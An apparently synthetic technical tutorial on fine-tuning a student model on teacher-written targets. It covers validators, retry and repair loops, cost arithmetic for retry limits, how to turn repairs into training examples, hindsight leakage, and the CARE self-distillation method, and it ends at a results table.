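# Using a large model as a teacher to write fine-tuning targets: repair calls, effort settings and the risks of teacher-generated data

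## Fine-tuning a student on answers written by a teacher

A large language model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the result is called a *base model*. Developers often adapt a base model to particular work by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it further on prompts paired with *targets*, the text it should produce for each prompt. People wrote the targets for early chat models, but today another model usually writes them. The model that writes the targets is called the *teacher*, and the model trained on them is called the *student*.

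Suppose a company wants a small model to turn short specifications into Python functions. It has thousands of specifications but few good functions to go with them, so it sends the specifications to a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, and trains the small model on the functions the frontier model writes.

### One example, from prompt to acceptance

One of the specifications reads: "Write `dedupe(items)`. Return the items as a list without repeats, in order of first appearance." This is the prompt. The teacher returns a candidate:

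```python
def dedupe(items):
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

A *validator* is any check that accepts or rejects a candidate as a target, such as a parser, a test suite, a reference answer or a judging model. Here a program parses the code and runs it on three inputs. `[3, 1, 3, 2]` must give `[3, 1, 2]`, `["a", "a"]` must give `["a"]`, and an empty list must give an empty list. The candidate passes, and the company stores the specification and the function as a training pair, along with the teacher's name and version. If the candidate had failed, the company could have asked the teacher again with the same prompt or made a repair call, which includes the rejected answer and the reason for its rejection. The *acceptance rate* is the share of candidates that pass across all specifications.

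The validator accepted the function because it passed three tests. But the call `dedupe([[1], [1]])` raises an error, because a Python set cannot hold lists. If the author of the specification wanted lists of lists to work, the pair is a *false acceptance*, a wrong answer that the validator accepts, and the student will train on it just as it does on correct answers.

Weak checks can leave many faulty answers in the training data. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write tasks and answers, and filtered them with simple rules on length, repetition and duplicates. One author then reviewed 200 examples and judged only 58% of the outputs correct and acceptable. Fine-tuning on the data still raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the faulty examples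 had the right format or were partly right. That explanation is plausible because GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text before fine-tuning. But it doesn't justify lenient checks on Python functions, where a nearly right answer fails.

NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a real pipeline similar to the example. NVIDIA collected 28,904 distinct competitive programming questions and checked them for overlap with the benchmarks it planned to use. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote several solutions to each question. NVIDIA then confirmed that each response contained a *reasoning trace* (the working a model writes before its final answer), extracted the code and checked its syntax. About 488,000 Python samples remained, or roughly 17 per question. A function with valid syntax but a wrong result would pass these checks. For mathematics, however, NVIDIA removed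 solutions that did not reach the expected answer. Performance on code kept improving as the dataset grew from 25,000 to 736,000 samples.

### The loss

Training now uses the accepted pair. Write $s$ for the prompt, $t_1, \dots, t_J$ for the tokens of the target, and $p_\theta(t_j \mid s, t_{<j})$ for the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to token $t_j$ after the prompt and the target's preceding tokens. The loss on this pair is

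$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid s, t_{<j}).$$

A token the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave 0.05 adds about 3.0. Each training step shifts the weights to lower the sum, which makes the teacher's answer more probable on similar prompts.

The sum covers only the tokens of the target. The student reads the specification as context but is not trained to write it. Wang and colleagues arranged this by setting the "prompt loss weight" in OpenAI's fine-tuning service to zero. If the target includes a reasoning trace, the trace's tokens count too, and when the trace is long they make up most of the sum. Some training programs take the mean over tokens instead of the sum, which changes the scale of the loss but not which tokens it covers.

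The variable name `seen`, the absence of comments and the choice of a set over a list enter the sum in the same way as the logic that makes the function correct. The student therefore lowers the loss by reproducing any regularity in the teacher's writing, whether or not it is part of the skill.

The formula also conditions each token on the teacher's preceding tokens. In use, the student continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes, so it can reach contexts that never appeared in the training targets. Lambert calls this exposure bias in the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* and presents as the remedy on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token.

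Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, so developers often use low-rank adapters, the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). This method freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With thin matrices of width $r = 8$, its correction has only 65,536 trainable numbers, using the formula $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023).

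### Why text alone is enough

"Distillation" is the everyday name for all this, but the word has an older and narrower sense. At every position a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a student can train to match the whole set of them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a study of machine translation, wrote this word-level loss as

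$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{k \in V} q(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j}) \, \log p_\theta(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j}),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $V$ the vocabulary. Suppose that after `seen =` the teacher gives 0.8 to a set and 0.15 to a list. Matching probabilities exposes the student to both options and their proportions, whereas the text contains only the set. Probabilities therefore carry more information per example, and the gradients they produce vary less. They also demand more. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities over the vocabulary, and, as Lambert points out, the two models must share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A developer who reaches a closed model through an API (an interface that takes prompts and returns answers) usually has neither.

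The way round this is to think about whole answers. Kim and Rush defined a second loss over complete sequences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t} q(t \mid s) \log p_\theta(t \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(t \mid s)\big].$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it directly. But the right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the teacher, and an ordinary API call draws one. The quantity inside the brackets is the fine-tuning loss from above, so the loss on each sampled answer is an unbiased estimate of the full sequence-level loss, and the provider doesn't need to share the teacher's probabilities.

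Lambert spells out what this loss is aiming at. It equals the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The loss is lowest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's, including its errors and mannerisms. Sampling settings can sharpen the distribution the student learns. NVIDIA, for example, sampled its code solutions at temperature 0.6, which favours the teacher's likelier tokens. If a validator filters the answers, the student instead approaches $q(t \mid s, \text{accepted})$, the teacher's distribution over answers that pass. Filtering removes the errors the validator can detect but leaves the relative proportions of passing answers unchanged, so it does not reduce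 habits that have no effect on whether the code passes.

For each source sentence, Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's most probable translation instead of sampling one, and trained the student on that single output. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality, and on English to German the single translations did better than word-level matching. The method worked even though the chosen translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German–English measurements, so it looks like a poor approximation of the teacher's distribution.

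### From translation to reasoning traces

Kim and Rush's students learned one task from a teacher trained for that task. At the end of 2022, *Self-Instruct* extended the idea to instructions in general. GPT-3 produced about 52,000 instructions from 175 tasks written by people, then served as the student itself. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a different model for each role. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, and Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B trained on them in three hours for under $100. Five of the authors compared the two models blind, and the student won 90 comparisons to the teacher's 89. This was a small test on everyday requests such as emails, and the student still made up facts more often than the teacher. It had also unintentionally been taught to give short answers like text-davinci-003's. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025),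 first published in January of that year, added reasoning to the targets. The company released smaller students that outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the method as plain fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning traces. The datasets grew as a result. By Lambert's approximate figures, Alpaca's data had 10 million tokens for 52,000 prompts, or about 190 per prompt, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had 10 billion for 1.2 million prompts, or over 8,000 per prompt.

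In 2026, training on teacher-written text is often the first step of a longer process. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the company had used data from existing open models, among them Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training. The company's announcement confirms this and specifies that it began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". That round used a small fraction of the compute. Most of the compute went to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own attempts, and Inkling made more than 30 million attempts. Inkling also shows that a student need not be small, since it has 975 billion parameters.

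The small share of compute used for this first round of training does not show how much of the teacher's influence remains in the finished model. Later training builds on the first round but can also overwrite its effects. Inkling's reasoning, for instance, grew terser during reinforcement learning, which Thinking Machines Lab attributes to pressure for efficiency. Outsiders would have trouble tracing the teacher's influence from the company's *Training Data Documentation*, whose entry on synthetic data states only that the company generates and uses it.

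Other developers use teachers at a later stage of training. According to Hugging Face's survey of their technical reports, the developers of DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra each trained separate specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and code, and merged them into one student by on-policy distillation. These teachers are usually no larger than the student. They are checkpoints of the same base model, each trained further in one area.

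### Permission to train on a teacher's answers

A developer who can collect a model's answers may still not have permission to train on them. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because the 2023 terms for text-davinci-003 prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so the company in the Python example has to read the ones in force for its teacher when it collects the data. Whether a narrow function-writer "competes" with a general model that also writes Python depends on the contract's wording. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. Such licences explain much of the appeal of open-weight teachers. Moonshot AI released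 the post-trained checkpoints of its model with *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and Thinking Machines Lab proposes using Inkling-Small, Inkling's lighter sibling, to generate synthetic data for other models. Open weights also give the developer the full reasoning trace, which, as Lambert notes, closed APIs stopped returning. The developer still has to read the teacher's licence, as well as the licence of the student's base model. The other legal reason for Alpaca's restriction was that the licence of its base model, LLaMA, ruled out commercial use.

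## Retries and repair calls

Some of the teacher's answers fail validation. Suppose that for the `dedupe` specification the teacher had returned this:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    return list(set(items))
```

A Python set does not keep order, so the function returns `[1, 2, 3]` for the test input `[3, 1, 3, 2]` instead of `[3, 1, 2]`. The validator rejects the function, and the company has a specification without a target. The company can drop the specification, send the same prompt again (a *retry*) or make a repair call.

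### The loop

With repair calls, the procedure for one specification looks like this:

```python
def make_target(spec, limit):
    candidate = teacher(spec)
    last_error = None
    for call in range(1, limit + 1):
        error = validate(candidate)          # None means accepted
        log(spec, candidate, error)
        if error is None:
            return candidate
        if call == limit or error == last_error:
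            return None                      # discard the prompt
        last_error = error
        candidate = teacher(spec, candidate, error)
```

Here `limit` is the most calls the company will pay for on one prompt. Every repaired candidate goes through the whole validator again, since a change that fixes one test can break another. A retry loop changes the last line to `candidate = teacher(spec)` and drops the comparison with `last_error`, because independent samples can hit the same error by chance.

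In a repair loop, a repeated error suggests that the teacher is stuck. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a loop that stops as soon as the same error message comes back twice, even if calls remain. It also distinguishes failed calls from rejected answers. When the teacher's API times out, there is nothing to repair, and counting the timeout as a rejection would make the acceptance rate look lower than it is. The catalogue also lists plausible but wrong answers as a failure, which the loop falsely accepts, so the teacher never gets a repair call for them.

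Other rejections concern only the form of an answer. For example, the teacher may wrap a correct function in an explanation, which makes the parser fail. A *format-only repair* changes only the wrapping, while a *content repair* changes what the function does. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that makes this distinction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes exam questions for testing models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checks them. Gemini may change only the structure of the output after a formatting error, but it may revise the question, the options or the answer marked as correct after an error of substance. In both cases the question goes back to the first check.

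When only the format is wrong, the company can often fix it without the teacher, using a few lines of code to extract the function from the surrounding text. If it calls the teacher, it should compare the function before and after, because a model asked to fix the format may also rewrite the function. Automatic correction also has limits. Handschuh and colleagues refuse to convert "ja" into "yes" because they consider that guessing.

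Mixing the two kinds of repair makes the statistics hard to interpret. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) measured repair on seven models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, 17.1 percentage points. But Arimbur attributes the model's low starting score partly to reasoning text that interfered with extracting the code, so some of the gain probably came from better formatting.

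### What each call samples from

A retry draws a fresh answer from the teacher's distribution $q(t \mid s)$. A repair call draws from

$$q(t' \mid s, t, e),$$

where $t$ is the rejected answer and $e$ the error message.

The answer that a retry loop accepts for a prompt is a sample from $q(t \mid s, \text{accepted})$, however many tries it took. Raising the limit therefore changes which prompts get a target but not the kind of target each prompt gets. An accepted repair comes from a different distribution, which depends on $t$ and $e$. These are *hindsight information*, which the student won't see when it is used. How much they affect the student depends on which text the company stores as the target.

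A retry also needs randomness, because a teacher that always picks its most likely token (*greedy decoding*) will return the same program. While preparing an experiment in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) encountered this problem and set the sampling temperature to 0.8 for every retry.

### How many tries to allow

Let $\rho$ be the probability that one answer to a given prompt passes. Then $k$ independent tries produce an accepted answer with probability $1 - (1-\rho)^k$. If $\rho = 0.6$ for every specification, three tries produce an accepted answer for $1 - 0.4^3 = 93.6\%$ of them.

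But specifications differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them pass at 0.95 and half at 0.25. The mean is still 0.6, and the first call still accepts 60%. Three tries, however, accept only

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.05^3 + 0.75^3\right) = 78.9\%.$$

Nearly all the easy specifications get a target on the first call, so the retries go to the hard ones. Someone who measured only the 60% pass rate would expect 15 more targets per hundred prompts than the company gets. When pass rates vary, applying the formula to their mean always overestimates how many prompts will get an accepted target in two or more tries.

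The cost per new target also changes. The table shows the total number of targets accepted after each call and how many calls the company pays for per new target at that step.

| Call | All at 0.6: total accepted | Calls per new target | Half at 0.95, half at 0.25: total accepted | Calls per new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 1.7 | 60.0% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 84.0% | 1.7 | 71.8% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 1.7 | 78.9% | 4.0 |

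With a uniform pass rate of 0.6, each target takes an average of $1/0.6$ calls, about 1.7, whatever the retry limit, and the company could keep retrying until every prompt had a target. In the mixed case, a limit of three calls averages 2.1 calls per accepted target, but each target added by the third call takes almost four. The company would have to allow eight tries per prompt to get past the 93.6% of prompts that three calls cover at the uniform rate.

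So the limit depends on how much one more target is worth. In the mixed case, an extra target is almost always for a hard specification. Hard specifications are half of the prompts but only 21% of the targets after one call and 37% after three, so a low limit saves money but leaves a dataset with too many specifications that are easy for the teacher.

Real prompts vary continuously in difficulty. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) models the chance of failure across problems with a Beta distribution. The share of problems still unsolved after $k$ tries then falls roughly as $k^{-\beta}$ for large $k$, where a smaller $\beta$ means more very hard problems. At $\beta = 0.5$, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many tries. Some specifications will never pass, for example because a test contradicts the text, and these use every call the limit allows.

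Three failures are weak evidence that a specification belongs in this group, because one with a 25% chance of passing each attempt still has a 42% chance of failing three in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes more generally that a series of attempts without a success does not show that the success probability is zero.

A pilot can replace the guesswork. The company draws $n$ answers for each of a few hundred specifications and counts the passes $c$ for each one. It then estimates the chance that $k$ tries would succeed as

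$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and averages over specifications. With three passes in ten, the estimate for three tries is 70.8%. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into $1-(1-\rho)^3$ gives 65.7%, which is too low on average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this bias in simulations and uses the binomial estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021.

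The same arithmetic applies to repair calls. In the mixed case, a plain retry succeeds on 29% of the specifications that failed once, so a repair call at the same price has to do better than 29%. If the repair call costs 50% more because it includes the rejected function and the error message, it has to succeed 44% of the time. Comparing repair with no second call would credit the error message with successes that a plain retry would also have produced.

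### Repairs against fresh samples

Several experiments make this comparison by counting solved tasks. None of them involves training a student on the answers, so they measure how many targets a budget yields but don't show how good those targets are for training. According to the statistical framework above, a similar inference is unjustified when developers train a model to succeed more often on single attempts, because success within $k$ tries "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training".

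In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write several programs for a problem, ran the tests, and asked the same model to explain and fix each failure. They compared the pass rate with that of an equal number of fresh samples, counting both original programs and repairs. For GPT-4 on APPS, a set of interview and competition problems, variety among the first programs mattered more than repeated repairs of each one. Ten first programs with one repair each passed 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh samples, while two first programs with ten repairs each passed 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh samples.

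Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at explaining their own mistakes, and tested this by changing who wrote the explanation. When a stronger model explained a weaker model's errors, repair beat fresh sampling at every budget they tried. They also asked 16 programmers to explain failures in 40 of GPT-4's programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations and 33.3% with its own. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. These gains are hard to get when the teacher is already the best model the company can buy, and the validator is a more likely source of better explanations.

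Verma's experiment separates the parts of a repair call more finely. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model, attempted 378 basic Python tasks. After a failure, each model got up to eight more tries in one of four conditions. Each retry gave the model the original prompt alone; its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong; the program with the actual test output; or the program, the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault in prose first. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

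| Model size | First answer only | Prompt alone | Program and notice | Program and test output | With written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than the first answer alone but 6.1 points lower than fresh samples. Repair with test output did not do significantly better than repair with the bare notice at any model size, and at 7 billion parameters the differences from fresh sampling were within chance.

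Verma attributes this to *anchoring*, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to write it again. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the failed program they followed, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples. Seeing the failed program did less harm when a model's first attempts were better. Across six configurations from two model families, the loss ranged from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks on the first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. A good teacher's failed program is often nearly right, so staying close to it does little harm.

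Arimbur's results for larger models fit this pattern. With up to four rounds of repair, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of HumanEval, against 79.9% with five fresh samples. Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair, at 93.3% against 90.9%, and Qwen3 32B reached 92.7% with either method. But the gap for the 70B model is only four problems, and repair used greedy decoding while the fresh samples used a temperature of 0.8. Repair also used fewer tokens in Arimbur's tests, but it stopped at the first success, while fresh sampling drew five samples for every problem. Verma let every condition stop early and found that fresh sampling used the fewest tokens at all three model sizes.

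The evidence favours retries for a weak teacher, but repair and retries perform similarly for a strong one on short functions. None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026. Repair may help more on harder tasks. Olausson and colleagues found that it improved GPT-3.5's results on competition problems by up to 34% over fresh sampling, although it helped little on APPS overall.

### How many rounds of repair

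Developers usually choose the limit on repair rounds by habit. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested up to ten rounds in six setups that generate code, write tests or translate programs between languages, each with three inexpensive models. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gain, and there was almost no improvement after five to seven. In a plain loop that writes tests for Java programs, the number of completed tasks rose by 267% in the first round, 92% in the second, about 12% in each of the next two, and 2% in the sixth.

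Arimbur found that two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gain from four. In Verma's experiment, two tries produced only about half of the gain from eight.

These curves could arise because the teacher has learned all it can from the error messages, or because the prompts differ in difficulty. Easy prompts pass early and hard ones remain, which produces the same shape even without error messages. Kiecker and colleagues had no condition with fresh samples, so their results can't separate the two causes. A limit of three or four calls is a sensible default where hard prompts have no special value.

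In one comparison, they ran a coding tool called OpenCodeInterpreter with and without the tests in its first prompt. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 871% when the prompt left out the tests, but by only 4.6% when it included them. The failure report had mostly supplied information that the company could have put in the first prompt.

### What the error message should contain

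Validators differ in how much they report. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four kinds of validator message on 50 small text adventures generated with TextWorld. The model had up to four calls to produce a correct plan of at most four commands. In one game, its plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open.

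With the plainest message, which stated only that the command was not admissible, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 14 of the 50 games and Llama 3.1 8B solved 8. Adding the bad command's position and text raised the totals only to 18 and 9. When the message also listed up to twelve admissible commands, the totals rose to 35 and 29. Putting the same information into labelled JSON fields gave 36 and 29, so the format made almost no difference.

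More calls did not make up for a poor message. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen solved 4 with the plain message whether it had four calls or eight. With the list of alternatives, going from four calls to eight raised the number of games solved from 11 to 12 for Qwen and from 9 to 11 for Llama.

In a game this small, a list of allowed commands nearly gives the answer away. Few code validators can produce such a list, but some can. For example, if a target must use one of five field names, the message should list all five. For `dedupe`, the useful message is "`dedupe([3, 1, 3, 2])` returned `[1, 2, 3]`, expected `[3, 1, 2]`", which shows that the order is wrong. Handschuh and colleagues report a similar effect in a very small sample, where the first repair request succeeded in 10 of 10 cases instead of 5 when the message stated the fix.

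### Which rejections to repair

The type of error helps predict whether a repair call will work. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, the models repaired about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of failures in which the program ran and returned the wrong result. A fresh sample might also have avoided the undefined name, so the percentages overstate how much the error message contributed.

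Repair has the clearest advantage over a plain retry when the message contains something the teacher could not have known, such as a required function name or an unstated rule about empty input. Without that information, a retry would keep failing for the same reason. A fresh sample has a good chance of avoiding the mistake in `list(set(items))`, because the specification already requires order of first appearance and the teacher chose a poor method. If the budget allows both, Olausson and colleagues' results support drawing several fresh answers first and then repairing each failure once.

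If the same complaint turns up across many specifications, the company may do better to fix the original prompt. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot arm and collected 252 that failed. Plain retries recovered 68.3% of them within five more tries. Adding a short instruction chosen to suit the failure, such as to grasp an object before lifting it, recovered 85.3%. But instructions taken from other kinds of failure did just as well (86.1%), as did one fixed instruction per task, so the gain seems to have come from general advice about the task. Showing the model its failed program and asking for an edit recovered only 21.4%, although the request was also worded differently.

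Aphale and Singh then put the fixed advice into the first prompt and tested it on 700 new scenes. Success on the first try rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. Success within six tries was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when the advice came only after a failure, but that difference could be due to chance. The new prompt also changed the general instruction to the model, so the advice may not account for all of the improvement.

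Moving a rule into the first prompt reduces repair calls and hindsight information. The company then has to decide whether to include the rule in the student's prompt too, since otherwise the student must infer it from the targets. The rule also has to suit every specification it accompanies. For example, the robot advice to grasp objects at the centre cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5% for a nut that the arm had to hold by its rim.

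## What to train on after a repair

A successful repair call leaves the company with more text than a success on the first call does. For the `dedupe` specification, a repair call that included the faulty `list(set(items))` version and the message about the wrong order produced this function:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

The keys of a Python dictionary are unique and stay in the order they were first inserted, so the function passes all three tests. The company now has the specification $s$, the rejected answer $t$, the error message $e$ and the accepted answer $t'$. It can build at least four kinds of training example from them.

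### Four training examples from one repair

| Training example | What the student reads | What the loss covers | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | Specification | The `dict` version | To write a correct function at the first attempt |
| Repair example | Specification, `set` version, error message | The `dict` version | To correct a function after a failed test |
| Whole exchange, faulty turn masked | The full conversation in order | Every answer except the `set` version | To work through a task that includes a failure |
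| Preference pair | Specification | The gap between the two versions | To favour the `dict` version over the `set` version |

The plain pair suits a student that gets one attempt. It has the same form as the pairs from first-call successes, so the company can mix the two. Its weakness is that the teacher wrote $t'$ after seeing $t$ and $e$, which the student won't see.

The repair example suits a student that will work with a validator, such as a coding agent that runs tests. If nobody runs tests once the student is deployed, it will never use the repair skill. The student also practises on the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from its own.

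For the whole exchange, let $x$ be the tokens of $s$, $t$, $e$ and $t'$ in order. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where the mask $m_i$ is 1 for tokens the student should learn to write and 0 for the rest. A simple mask covers everything the model would write itself, including the `set` version. The student then learns to answer the specification with `list(set(items))` and to correct it after a complaint, and if no complaint comes, the wrong function is its final answer. Setting $m_i = 0$ on the faulty turn avoids this, while the student still reads the turn as context.

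With one failure and one repair, the masked loss is the same as the loss on the repair example, because both condition on $s$, $t$ and $e$ and cover only $t'$. Training on the whole exchange becomes useful when there are good steps before the fault. An agent may open the right file and reproduce the bug before it makes a bad edit, and masking only that edit keeps the good steps in the training data. But this requires knowing which edit was bad, and a test suite usually checks only the final result. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic, 2025) avoids this problem by building the exchange backwards. A program damages a correct function one to five times, then reverses each change with an editing command. The faulty code comes from the program, so every command the student imitates is correct. The case for masking is based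 on the form of the loss, not on an experiment comparing training with and without the mask.

A preference pair needs a different loss. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(t' \mid s)}{p_0(t' \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(t \mid s)}{p_0(t \mid s)}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the student before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength. Only the gap between the two terms matters. Suppose the student starts by giving the `dict` version a probability of 0.20 and the `set` version 0.40, and ends with 0.10 and 0.02. The expression in brackets has risen from 0 to $2.3\beta$, so the loss has fallen, yet the correct function is half as likely as before. All other answers together have gone from 0.40 to 0.88, and the pair contains no information about whether they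 are any good.

### Hindsight information in the target

Hindsight information can enter a plain pair openly, through the wording:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    # Fixed: the previous version lost the order
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

Some repaired targets mention a previous version or its errors, but the student will have no previous version when it is in use. If it trains on many of these targets, it will write comments about errors that never happened. A text search for phrases like "previous version" and "the error" finds many of them.

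Other cases leave no mark in the wording. Suppose the validator also tests that `dedupe(None)` returns an empty list, which the specification doesn't mention. After the error message, the teacher adds `if items is None: return []`. For a different specification the hidden test might require an exception instead. The student sees neither message, so the best it can do is match the average over them:

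$$\bar q(t' \mid s) = \sum_{t,\,e} q(t, e \mid s)\; q(t' \mid s, t, e, \text{accepted}).$$

If 30% of the repaired answers to similar specifications contain the line about `None`, the student will write it about 30% of the time, whether or not it is needed. It has learned to state a guess as if it knew the rule. (A mismatch between the prompts used for generation and for training can also teach misbehaviour, not only guessing.)

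The company can check a target by asking whether someone who had read only the specification could justify it. The `dict` version passes because the specification already asked for order of first appearance. The line about `None` fails, so the company should either add the rule to the student's prompt or store the answer only as a repair example, where the student can read the message.

Repair examples can also contain hindsight, if their author knew more than the error message shows. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix broken proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. The student reads a broken proof and the compiler's message, then writes an explanation, a suggested fix and the corrected proof. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanations and suggested fixes for the training examples. Where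 the fault was a wrongly chosen theorem, it also received a "cheatsheet" naming the right one and had to begin its fix with the replacement. The student has to name that theorem without the cheatsheet, before it has written any of the proof. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, repaired 27.4% of test proofs after training with explanations and 31.2% after training without them. The explanations also take up part of the training loss, so hindsight may not be the cause of the lower score.

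### Keeping hindsight with the teacher

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe more thorough checks in *CARE*. Their 31-billion-parameter model handles customer service for Meituan's food-delivery business. It learns from its own failures in live conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol writes the repairs. For each failure, they find the earliest decision the model got wrong and cut the conversation there. The student's input is the exact request the model received at that moment. It leaves out the wrong reply, the rest of the conversation, the outcome and the diagnosis, which all count as hindsight.

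The repair changes only that decision, and as little of it as possible. GPT-5.6 Sol may use hindsight to recognize that the reply was wrong, but it must not make the new reply more specific than the input allows. In one example, a status tool had returned only "not picked up", and the model told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair may drop that claim, but it may not insert an order status that appeared later. The repair must also follow the company policy in force at the time of the failure.

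A separate verifier then checks each repair on seven points, including whether the model was at fault and whether the change stays within the one decision. A single failed check excludes the repair. The `None` line would fail the rule on specificity. Before training, a program reads every example back through the data loader to confirm that the diagnosis and the repair are absent from the student's input.

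CARE uses the repair in a way that doesn't make its text a target. The student writes a fresh answer $y$ to the original input. A frozen copy of the same model reads the input plus a note $I$ containing the diagnosis, the rejected answer and the repair, and computes its own probabilities for each next token of $y$. The loss at token $j$ is

$$\ell_j(\theta) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{v \in S_j} q(v \mid s, I, y_{<j}) \log \frac{q(v \mid s, I, y_{<j})}{p_\theta(v \mid s, y_{<j})}\Big),$$

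where $q$ now stands for the informed copy and $S_j$ for its 32 most likely tokens. Jiang and colleagues call this on-policy self-distillation.

On the `dedupe` specification, the student and the copy would assign similar probabilities to the tokens in `def dedupe(items):` and `return list(`, so those tokens would add almost nothing to the loss. At the next token, the student favours `set` and the copy, which has the repair in its context, favours `dict`, so nearly all of the training signal falls there. The method works with a closed teacher because it only needs probabilities from the student's own weights. It still needs the rule against overly specific repairs, because a copy with the `None` test in its context would train the student towards the same guess.

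### Imitation, preferences and self-distillation compared

Jiang and colleagues trained one version of their model in three ways on the same 280 repairs and tested the resulting models on 559 simulated conversations.

| Training | Conversations passed | Conversations with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 95.2% | 4.1% |
| Imitation of the repairs (plain pairs) | Unusable | Unusable |
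| Preference pairs (DPO) | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| Self-distillation | 94.1% | 2.0% |

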